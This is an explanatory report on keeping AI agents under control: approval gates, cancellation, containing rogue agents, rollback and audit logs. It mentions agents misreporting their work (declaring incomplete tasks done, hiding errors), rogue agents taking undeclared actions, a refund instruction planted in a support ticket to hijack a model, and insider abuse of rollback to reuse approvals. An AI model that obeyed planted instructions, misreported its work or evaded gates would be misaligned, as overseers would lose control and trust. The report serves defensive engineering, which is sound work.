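The frameworks differed most in this test. LlamaIndex and OpenAI's kit passed. OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit on any tool it cannot interrupt, so a developer discovers the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the payment still goes through. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the action took effect after that limit expired. The two passing frameworks show that designers can avoid this failure.

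### What Temporal fixed

One possible remedy is to run agents on software built to survive interruptions. Temporal, a platform for long-running business processes, records every completed action so that a process can resume after a crash without repeating work. Khan ran equivalent tests on Temporal.

The journal prevented the action from repeating when Khan shut down the program after it had acted, delivered the approval, and had a fresh copy rebuild the run from the journal. But a parallel action took effect during an approval pause, as in the agent frameworks, and an action that exceeded its time limit took effect after the caller had learned of the timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly report to Temporal that they are still running, because Temporal sends the cancel order in its replies to those reports. A tool that did not report ran to completion.

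Khan does not count these results as broken promises, because Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Still, a company that moves to such a platform solves only one of the four problems.

### How often models trigger the approval gap

The approval gap matters only if an agent makes several requests at once. To measure how often this happens, Khan gave five models ten office tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which a model requested a sensitive action together with at least one harmless lookup. Of the runs in which the model requested the sensitive action, GPT-4o combined the requests in 14 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o combined the requests in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, while Claude combined them in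 34 runs of the transfer task.

Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and ran the three tasks most likely to cause a leak. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Every run in which the model combined the requests produced a leak. This was largely expected, because Khan's workflow had the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, a layout that earlier tests had shown to leak. Khan himself says the result is close to what the mechanism predicts. If the action had come after the approval pause, the same requests from the same models would have waited. The test does confirm that models produce the triggering pattern without being asked to work in parallel.

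On ordinary tasks, GPT-4o and Claude rarely combined a change with another tool call. Khan recorded 431 turns in which one of them used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. They requested a change in 71 turns and never combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. The software allows the leak, but the models' habits usually prevent it in everyday use.

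That behavior can change with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs also appear in τ-bench, where 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. An attacker can also cause a model to combine requests. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside its lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with seven for Claude and none for a Gemini model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine requests more or less often.

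### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has only three options when one action needs approval. It can make the others wait, let them through during the pause, or check each action at a separate point just before it takes effect. Making them wait sacrifices speed, while the separate check preserves both speed and the approval barrier. Khan built a program called SoundGate to provide this check. A framework could include one itself, but an external check works with several frameworks and does not depend on each maintainer to make a fix.

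SoundGate runs as a separate process. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it, called a wrapper, sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a key for the action, such as "payout:4417". The wrapper performs the action only if SoundGate replies that it may. SoundGate applies four rules in this order.

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the same run has already had permission for the same key, refuse it as a repeat.
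3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it again.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.

In the payout example, both requests would reach SoundGate. If the developer had marked both as needing approval, they would wait, and a rejection would leave the account open and the money in place. Harmless lookups would continue because they do not go through the gate. A payout on a worker thread could still finish its preparations after a cancellation, but SoundGate would refuse permission for the payment.

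In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation he had found in the six frameworks and released the legitimate actions. The 1,200 live-model runs produced no leaks with the gate in place. Khan developed both the gate and the tests, but he has made the code available for others to check. He also fixed two bugs in the gate itself. Random testing exposed one that let it approve the same action twice, and a systematic search of its possible states found another in how it recorded late rejections.

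In 20 simulated retail conversations with automatic approval, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, and the conversations lasted about 37 seconds with or without it. The gate refused none of the 20 writes, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on how often the agent completes its task. A more durable mode, which saves each decision to disk before replying so that a crash cannot erase it, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a person needs to approve a write.

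The rule against repeats works only if a retry has the same key as the original request. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent's model writes each request anew, so a retry may differ from the original and get a different key. If the key is a fingerprint of the whole request, a payout labelled "balance refund" and a retry labelled "refund of balance" have different keys, and the customer receives the money twice. A key made from the type of action and the account number, like those in Khan's own integrations, would catch the repeat. Conversely, if two different payouts have the same key, the gate refuses a legitimate payment, which someone is likely to notice.

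SoundGate also depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool call that can change something must pass through the gate. The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to put it around each of those tools, and finding them in a large system takes most of the effort. Any tool the developer misses runs without a check. Calls to tools that don't exist can also bypass the gate. Llama generated names for such tools in 117 of 1,000 runs, and some harnesses may pass unknown names to a general-purpose program that tries to carry out the request.

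Khan uses the operating system to enforce the route. On Linux, an administrator can allow a tool's process to connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it tries to act, which is easier to notice than a tool that silently bypasses the gate. This restriction covers e-mail, payments and other actions that travel over a network. Messages between programs on the same machine and changes to shared files need further restrictions, which Khan tested separately. He has not tested an equivalent on other operating systems.

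SoundGate is fail-closed, meaning it blocks actions if it fails. An action can wait indefinitely for an absent approver, so Khan added an optional timer that rejects the action after a set period. The gate can't recall an action it has released. It also enforces bad decisions, including those of an approver who has begun to approve everything out of fatigue.

### Stopping a fault that has spread

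SoundGate can hold the actions of a run that an operator has chosen to stop. With several agents, the operator also needs to know which ones have relied on bad data. Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues described in a November 2026 preprint, records what each agent has read and passed on. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses this record to find every agent that the output has reached. It then offers two responses. A full quarantine pauses all the affected agents and blocks their outgoing actions. A selective cut lets them keep working but blocks the routes by which they could cause protected effects, such as commands to a device.

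To choose the cut, Airlock looks for the set of blocks that separates the bad data from all protected actions at the least cost to healthy work. It counts a block only if it can arrive in time:

*t*<sub>now</sub> + *β* + *L* < *d*,

where *t*<sub>now</sub> is the current time, *β* an allowance for planning, *L* the expected time for the order to reach the machine and *d* the earliest moment at which the harmful action could take effect. With the default values of 50 milliseconds for *β* and 400 for *L*, a block can count against an action due in one second but not against one due in 300 milliseconds. Because these are estimates, Airlock keeps its temporary blocks in place until every machine involved has confirmed the orders and reported what happened before they arrived. In the main tests this took a median of 0.18 seconds.

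Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with LangGraph and with A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents assign tasks to one another. They ran the same work on each system and introduced either bad data or a rogue agent that took undeclared actions and started further tasks. A run was clean if no action based on the fault reached a protected destination after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work that survived without rework.

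| Control | Clean runs, bad data | Clean runs, rogue agent | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | No median given |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
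| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock: selective cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling everything contained the fault but discarded all the healthy work. Returning LangGraph to an earlier checkpoint also contained the fault, but the rerun repeated 25 external actions. Rollback in general carries this risk.

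LangGraph's cancel command passed all 24 of these runs, although it had failed Khan's test. The two results are compatible because a cancel command can prevent nearly all future actions without stopping one already under way. Khan cancelled while a tool was in the middle of an action, whereas most of the harmful actions in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues had not yet started when the alert fired.

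The two Airlock responses differed less than they appear to in the table. In matched runs, the selective cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than the quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The cut had a clear advantage when a rogue agent was spreading its fault as fast as the test allowed. It kept all the healthy work, while the quarantine kept 54 percent. For slower faults, the quarantine is simpler and sends fewer than half as many control messages.

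The researchers also tried Airlock with real language models and physical lamps. A group of agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, into which the researchers inserted a false booking. In every run with the false booking, the agent that read it accepted it. Without containment, the agents issued wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, 60 in the runs with a Qwen model and 75 in 20 runs with other models. With either Airlock response, they issued none. A separate recorder showed that none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock had held reached a lamp.

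The responses had different effects on an assistant that answered questions about the day's schedule. When the false booking entered at the top of the group, the quarantine silenced the assistant, so all six questions went unanswered. With the cut, the assistant answered five correctly and failed only on the question about the affected room. In the household service described earlier, the bad schedule had already entered the assistant's memory. The cut protected the lamp by stopping the harmful actions, but it did not repair the memory that had caused them, and the assistant gave no correct answers afterwards.

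### Where Airlock fails

In 36 further runs, the researchers alerted Airlock to a later symptom instead of the fault's source, and it began containment at the symptom, which was always one step after the source. Nine runs leaked, all in a workflow where the source had also sent bad data to a separate branch that did not pass through the symptom. An alert that identifies only the damage can therefore let part of the fault spread.

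Scale is another limit. A single coordinator collects the records from every machine, and it could not keep up with 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites. The records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. In tests of that workflow on 16, 32 and 63 sites, only one of 22 runs in total was clean. Airlock detected that its information was incomplete, and it did not declare the fault contained or lift any blocks early. But it could not stop actions that took effect before the records reached it. Zhan and colleagues put the practical limit of the prototype at roughly ten agents on three machines.

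Airlock also adds 165 to 836 milliseconds of record-keeping to each handover between agents. When the agents had substantial work to do, total running times stayed within 8.5 percent of A2A's. Like SoundGate, Airlock requires every protected action to pass through it. It also assumes that faulty agents do not deliberately try to evade its controls, so the results do not apply to agents that do.

### From a failing test to a failure rate

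These tests prove that the failures exist and show their causes, but how often they would harm a particular company depends on how its agents work. For the approval gap, suppose the agents make *n* approval requests a day. A fraction *s* of them share a step with another consequential action that has no gate of its own, and the staff would have rejected a fraction *q* of those. The expected number of harmful leaks a day is

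*n* × *s* × *q*.

With 1,000 requests a day, 2 percent sharing a step and 5 percent rejected, the result is one a day. If only 0.02 percent share a step, the result is one every 100 days. The τ-bench results suggest that *s* is small for many kinds of work, but the tests used simulated conversations and two models.

Public bug reports do not show how often stop controls fail, because nobody knows how many runs produced them. Khan searched the frameworks' issue trackers and found 13 reports, all by other people, of stop controls failing: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated actions and two about cancellation. None of the five about parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding, although an operator might not notice that an action had taken effect before the rejection. Most of the 13 reports came from the framework with the largest public tracker.

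The results are also specific to the versions tested. Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, and Zhan and colleagues were already using 1.2.16. A company can run Khan's tests on its own version without a model or a paid account, and repeat them after each update. To estimate the rate, it needs its own logs of how often approval requests shared a step with another action and how often staff rejected them.

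## Rollback: how it works and what experiments show

A gate can block actions that have not yet taken effect, but staff still have to repair what the agent changed before the stop. Rollback can restore files and databases, but it can also erase correct work other people have done since the snapshot.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

The simplest snapshot is a full copy. If a workspace holds 20 gigabytes and the agent takes 50 steps, copying everything after each step fills a terabyte and makes the agent wait every time. Copy-on-write stores only the changes. At each snapshot, the file system freezes the existing files and sends new writes to an empty layer on top of them. When a program reads a file, it gets the version in the highest layer that contains it. When the agent edits a frozen file, the system copies the affected part into the top layer and changes the copy, so the original stays unchanged.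 To roll back, the system discards the layers above the snapshot and adds an empty one.

Agents usually change very little at each step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repairing software changed an average of about 0.005 percent of the file data and 12.2 percent of the running programs' memory per step. At that rate, storing the file changes for 50 snapshots of the 20-gigabyte workspace would take about 50 megabytes. Snapshots stay this small only if the system copies just the parts of a file that changed. DeltaBox copies blocks of four kilobytes, but on some file systems the same method copies the whole file, so adding one line to a one-gigabyte log would use another gigabyte of storage.

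The top layer shows which files changed, so staff can use it to start a diff. For a database, the diff is a list of changed rows with their old and new values. A diff does not show who made each change, so staff also need the logs. Snapshots should be protected by a password the agent does not have, because otherwise the agent could delete both the data and the snapshots needed to restore it.

### Restoring the agent and its surroundings to the same moment

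Suppose an agent has wrongly closed a customer's account. If staff restore only the database, the agent's conversation still describes the account as closed, and the agent may then archive the customer's files. If they restore only the conversation, the account stays closed but the agent has no record of closing it, and it may conclude that the customer did.

Rollback has to restore files and running programs together. Dong and colleagues explain that if only the files are restored, a running program still holds in memory the contents of files that no longer exist on disk. If only the program is restored, it works on files that have changed since the checkpoint. DeltaBox therefore captures both between two actions, when no file is half-written, and makes a checkpoint available only once both parts are complete. During a restore, the program waits until the matching files are in place.

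*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rolls back files, running programs and database changes but leaves the conversation intact, adding a notice that describes the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts. The agent keeps its knowledge of the failed attempt, but it also keeps old messages about changes that no longer exist and has to work out which messages still hold.

Many agents also store notes that last from one task to the next, such as user preferences and lessons from past work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a poisoned note can take effect long after the session in which an attacker planted it. If the snapshot doesn't include these notes, the agent can return to a clean workspace and repeat the same mistake.

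### Choosing a snapshot

The latest snapshot often already contains the error, because errors can enter a run long before anyone sees them. Wang and colleagues found that in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the fault entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a one-hour run, that would mean a fault at about 11 minutes and a visible symptom about 40 minutes later. If the company takes a snapshot every five minutes but keeps only the last six, it will probably have deleted the clean ones by the time anyone looks for them.

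Rolling back too far discards good work, so a sensible rule is to restore the latest snapshot that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. The recovery system for agents in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule. Finding the right snapshot requires diagnosing the failure. If the agent misread a date format at 10:05 and made its first wrong change at 10:20, a snapshot from 10:15 has clean data but still contains the misreading, so the agent would make the same wrong change again.

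For the same reason, a restore often isn't enough. In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The exact numbers are uncertain because they rely on the model's judgements, but they suggest that staff should also change the instructions, the permissions or the input before letting the agent continue.

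### The order of a safe rollback

When an agent has damaged a live system, staff should work in this order.

1. **Stop the agent.** Otherwise it can damage the restored data again.
2. **Block late effects.** Close the gate or revoke the credentials, and find out what has happened to requests already under way. A payment still in progress on a worker thread could otherwise arrive after the restore.
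3. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the logs, the conversation and the damaged data to storage that the restore will not overwrite.
4. **Inspect the diff.** Separate the agent's changes from everyone else's and decide which to reverse.
5. **Restore** the data and the agent's own state to the same moment.
6. **Reconcile what left the system.** Compare the restored data with the mail server's and payment provider's records, then correct or offset whatever does not match.

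The third step delays the repair, but it preserves the damaged data, which may be the only record of correct work done since the snapshot. Staff can also return to that data if the restore turns out to be a mistake. Reversing the wrong thing can add to the harm, as happened in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital removed new software from servers that were working properly.

Planarian automates part of this sequence. According to Guo and colleagues, the system first waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then stops the sandbox, reverses the changes to remote services, restores the files and restarts the programs. Planarian deals with remote services before local files, but a person repairing a live system usually does better to fix the data first, so that any message to customers is true when they read it. In both cases, the agent should stay stopped until the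 repair is finished.

### Compensation

The method for offsetting actions that nobody can erase comes from databases. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with transactions that run for so long that locking the data until the end would hold up everyone else. They divided the work into shorter transactions, *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, which commit one at a time, and paired them with compensating transactions, *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If the work fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

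*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

Rollback order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates an invoice and then charges a card against it, the rollback must refund the charge before cancelling the invoice, because the refund has to reference the invoice.

Compensation offsets an action but does not erase it. Other people can see the intermediate state and act on it. For example, a customer who receives a mistaken refund may spend it before the company asks for it back.

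Compensating actions can also fail. A hotel may refuse to cancel a booking, or the program may crash halfway through. The system can try again if repeating the compensation does no harm, but some failures need a person to resolve them. If the compensations are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *m* succeed is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. With 44 actions to offset and a 99 percent success rate for each, there is about a 36 percent chance that at least one fails, so a company needs a list of unfinished compensations and someone to work through it.

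Guo and colleagues' Planarian prototype applies compensation to databases. A program between the agent and the database saves the old values of any rows that a command will change or delete, runs the command, and records any rows the command added. The three steps form a single transaction, so no change can go through without the information needed to reverse it. If the program can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request before it runs. A similar program for e-mail would block an agent from sending any messages until a developer had defined what counts as taking a message back.

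### A worked restore

A company takes a snapshot of its customer database at 10:00. An agent then starts processing cancellations but reads the wrong column. By 10:20 it has wrongly cancelled 40 subscriptions, changing one row for each. It has also e-mailed three of the customers and refunded $180 to one. Meanwhile, a colleague has corrected the phone numbers of five other customers. Staff stop the agent, close the gate and copy the evidence.

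The diff lists 45 changed rows. The database log shows that the agent's account changed 40 of them and the colleague's account changed five. If the agent had been using the colleague's password, staff would have to sort the rows by hand.

| Method | Agent's 40 rows | Colleague's 5 rows | 3 e-mails | $180 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore to 10:00 | Recovered | Lost | Still in inboxes | Still paid |
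| Selective restore | Recovered | Kept | Still in inboxes | Still paid |
| Compensation | Reactivated, if every action succeeds | Kept | Followed by corrections | Recovered if the customer repays |

A **full restore** is quick and needs no decisions about individual rows. It brings back the 40 subscriptions but also the five wrong phone numbers, which someone has to correct again from the copy of the 10:20 data. It also erases the database's record of the refund, so the customer's row shows a normal paid subscription even though she got her money back. If she calls to ask about the cancellation, a clerk who sees no refund may issue another.

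A **selective restore** returns only the agent's 40 rows to their 10:00 values. It loses none of the colleague's work here because she edited different rows. If she had corrected a phone number in one of the 40, staff would need to restore only the subscription field in that row. A change that looks correct but relies on the agent's mistake is harder to handle. For example, the colleague might have closed a customer's support ticket because the subscription appeared to have ended. The diff would show that change as hers, and only someone who knew why she made it could tell that it was wrong.

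**Compensation** uses only new actions. Staff reactivate the subscriptions, write to the three customers and ask for the $180 back. The database then shows that each subscription ended and began again. This record is useful for an audit, but the restart may begin a new billing period. The agent changed the rows before sending its e-mails, so undoing its steps in strict reverse order would mean telling customers that their subscriptions were active before staff had reactivated them. If the company can't recover the refund, it can record it as credit towards the next bill.

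The best repair is to restore the rows selectively, then compensate for the e-mails and the refund. Planarian's saved values could also reverse the 40 row changes without touching the other five. However, Guo et al. guarantee a consistent result only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses, and here a colleague was editing the same database.

### Requests that change after a restore

After a restore, the agent's model may write its payment request again with a new reference number. The idempotency key then fails to prevent a duplicate payment, as can happen with any reworded retry. Khan's tests showed that some frameworks also repeat completed steps when they resume.

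*ACRFence* (2026) tests this with a hostile service that crashes the agent just after an irreversible action, in this case a payment. The harness, Claude Code running a Qwen model, restores its last checkpoint, and the agent sends the payment again with a new reference. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten trials with the same model and no checkpoints did. This shows that the restore was responsible, but the test was small and designed to provoke the fault, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary restores cause duplicates.

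*ACRFence* also describes how insiders can abuse rollback. An employee has an agent obtain a single-use approval and use it, then rewinds the agent to just after it got the approval and directs it to do something else. The restored agent has an approval that looks unused.

In *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines several ways that rollback can break the continuity of a run, one approval leads to two payments.

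1. LangGraph saves a checkpoint in which someone has approved an invoice but the agent has not yet paid it.
2. The agent submits the payment, and the payment service completes it.
3. The run fails before LangGraph saves the result. The attacker controls the service that supplies the receipt, so the failure can come at exactly this point.
4. LangGraph restores the checkpoint, in which the payment is still due, and the agent pays again.

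The payment service worked correctly throughout, but the two requests had no stable key in common.

The remedy is to take the key from something a restore does not change. When staff approve a refund, for example, the approval system can issue a number that the gate attaches to the payment. A second attempt has the same number even if the model words its request differently, so the provider refuses it. Operators must also keep the record of used approvals outside the snapshot, or a restore will make them look unused. Some providers discard keys after a set period, so a restore to last week's snapshot could still repeat last week's payments.

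Another remedy, used by *ACRFence*, is to log the result of each irreversible action and return that result to the restored agent instead of performing the action again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) measures how five frameworks resume with three kinds of storage, then adds a similar repair to the software that saves and loads checkpoints. If the system crashes after making a payment but before logging it, someone still has to ask the payment provider whether the money was sent.

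### Rollback that helps an agent finish its task

Most experiments on agent rollback test whether agents complete more tasks if they can undo their own mistakes. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system saves the conversation and the workspace files before each of the model's decisions. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

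The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has five to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement the agent has not met, and the run ends if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers compared AgentRewind with agents that continued from where they were, agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts, and agents whose actions a safety model reviewed beforehand.

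AgentRewind did best with both models in this comparison. With GPT-5.4, it completed 87.8 percent of tasks, compared with 62.2 percent for agents that carried on. The advantage was largest on long tasks. In another test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from the same point, once by carrying on and once with AgentRewind. Carrying on rescued 8 percent of the runs, while AgentRewind rescued 30 percent.

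One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files without altering them, including six that were deliberately faulty. The agent that carried on after its mistakes repaired the library, but it overwrote the six files and could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started over recovered the files on each of its 26 attempts but lost the repairs. The agent using AgentRewind also overwrote the files, but it returned to the step just before that mistake and met all ten of the task's requirements.

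The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than no rollback. The agent then had no memory of changes that were still on disk. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox to prevent this mismatch. Restoring the files but not the conversation was only slightly better than no rollback. Planarian also leaves the conversation in place, so it may have the same weakness, but Guo and colleagues did not compare the two systems.

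The assignments suited AgentRewind because many involved operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, and because the agents were reliably told of each failure, which agents in real use often are not. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks made by other researchers. Agents scored 83.1 percent there with AgentRewind, compared with 78.7 percent when they carried on and 70.8 percent when they started again.

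Yu and colleagues give the agent less control over rollback. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate call to the same model reviews the run and decides. This reviewer also checks the run at intervals, sooner when the run looks doubtful, in case the agent has missed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system finds the part of the run that probably caused the failure and chooses a checkpoint within it. The system keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but discards statements about the current state, such as which objects the agent is holding, because the restore may have made them false.

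The tests compared this method, RIR, with five others on household tasks in a text simulation, simulated science experiments, and questions that require research with tools. Of the five, ReAct is an ordinary agent loop without a recovery method. Self-Refine and Reflexion give the agent feedback on its mistakes, LATS searches through alternative courses of action, and GA-Rollback restores earlier states.

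| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Self-Refine | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| LATS | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The figures are average success rates across the three benchmarks. RIR had the highest average with every model, although Reflexion beat it on the research questions with Qwen3.8-27B. GA-Rollback did worse than the ordinary loop with two of the three models. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task and RIR about once. The methods differ in other ways too, but frequent rollback clearly doesn't guarantee better results.

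Rollback and reflection each helped little alone but more when combined. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary loop succeeded in 67.9 percent of cases, rollback alone in 69.4 percent, reflection alone in 70.5 percent and the two together in 76.8 percent. An agent that returns to an earlier state without knowing why it failed tends to fail again, as the AgentRewind results also suggest.

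Letting the agent write its own note is risky. If hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, its note may carry them into the restored conversation. After a suspected attack, it is safer for staff to write the note.

### How much snapshots slow an agent down

An agent can return only to a state the system has saved, so the resources needed for each snapshot affect how much work a rollback loses. Dong and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which an agent tried many possible software repairs, saving its state about 26 times per run and returning to an earlier state about 28 times. They compared DeltaBox with five other ways of restoring both files and running programs.

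| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine, changes only | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| File copy with CRIU, a tool that saves running programs | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox restores quickly because it keeps a frozen copy of the running program in memory and duplicates it when needed. If it has discarded that copy to save space, a restore takes 9.3 milliseconds. It saves each state while the agent is already waiting for its model to respond, so saving adds almost no delay. Saving and restoring added 1 to 2 percent to the running time, compared with 64 to 86 percent for E2B and 74 to 104 percent for CubeSandbox.

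The faster restore matters to an agent that rolls back many times in one task, but makes little difference to staff repairing an incident, who may spend ten minutes reading the diff before a restore that takes either two milliseconds or half a second. Staff benefit more from the low-overhead saves, which make it practical to take a snapshot after every action, so the nearest clean one is only a step before the mistake.

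Guo and colleagues measured similar slowdowns for Planarian. They recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them without snapshots and with Planarian. For the system-administration and software-building tasks, they also replayed the calls with full snapshots of the sandbox. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1 percent to the running time and full snapshots added 20 percent. On 16 software-building tasks, Planarian added under 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent. On 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3 percent, including the time to save the old rows and reverse the changes at the end.

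Agents also used Planarian to retry computer games. In a Mario game, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as much as one without snapshots, and in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft it scored 1.4 times as much. Part of the gain may have come from the snapshots themselves, which can alter a game's timing. An agent that took snapshots but could not go back also scored higher than one without snapshots, though lower than one that could go back.

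### Rollback that repairs harm

Higher task scores in these experiments provide little evidence about whether a company could recover from an incident. The agent usually works in a sandbox where nobody else is making changes, so a mistaken rollback only wastes time. In a live system, it can erase other people's work. The agent may also have sent messages or moved money, and staff need to preserve the evidence of what it did.

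AgentRewind restores only the workspace files, and DeltaBox reverses nothing on remote services. Planarian comes closest to repairing harm because it reverses changes to a remote database. But the database experiment measured running time and did not include cases where a colleague was making changes, an e-mail had already been sent, or a compensating action failed.

Other research has a similar gap in recovery. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". They say the collection covers a chosen area and is not exhaustive. Guo and colleagues compared nine earlier systems and found that six could not restore anything on remote services, two could, and one could in part.

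Companies therefore have to plan for external effects themselves. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a change to an agent, and placing stricter controls on them. It also says staff should test rollback, and that rollback should cover tool versions, settings and stored memory as well as the earlier prompt. The company in the worked example could let its agent change subscription rows, which staff can restore, but hold every refund and customer e-mail for approval. The test should include some correct edits that a colleague makes after the snapshot, to check that they survive.

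## Measurements of monitoring and alerts

In the restore example, staff could keep a colleague's five corrections because the database log recorded her account on those rows and the agent's account on the other 40. Staff also need logs to find the agent doing the damage before they stop it. Monitors use similar records to raise alerts.

### What to record about each action

A log entry should record the agent that acted, the authority it acted under, the credential it used, what it changed, and an identifier for reversing the change, such as a transaction number. An entry for a wrongly closed account might look like this:

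| Field | Example | Use in a stop | Use in an undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Account closer 7, run 5512 | Which run to halt | Which other changes to check |
| Authority | Billing manager's order to close dormant accounts | Whom to call | Whether anyone approved this closure |
| Credential | Database key 31 | Which key to revoke | Where else the agent could have made changes |
| Change | Account 4417, open to closed, 10:20 | How fast the damage is growing | The value to restore |
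| Handle | Snapshot of 10:15, customer notice 882 | Whether the damage can wait | What to restore and which notice to correct |

If one agent starts others, each entry also needs the identifier of the parent run. Otherwise staff may halt the parent and leave its children running. Handles matter most for payments, because staff who know only that the agent refunded $180 can't tell which of several $180 refunds to recover.

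The log shows which agent acted only if agents don't share credentials. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga recommends giving each agent a separate, short-lived credential and keeping a list of every agent's owner, access and underlying model.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

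An agent's account of its work can be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts for misbehaviour such as declaring incomplete tasks done and concealing errors. A database can record a closure when it commits the change, whatever the agent reports. The Mitiga executive therefore advises companies to treat the agent's account as an unverified claim and rely on the receiving system's log, stored where the agent cannot alter it.

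The harness's log is still useful to compare with the database's. If the harness logged a request for a closure that the database never recorded, the closure may be waiting in a queue. If the database recorded a closure that the harness never requested, something bypassed the harness, perhaps a script that the agent left running. Staff can match the two logs reliably only if both include the same identifier for each request.

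A log should also keep working when someone switches off the control it records. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the same setting disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts separately, so it later ran another classifier over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

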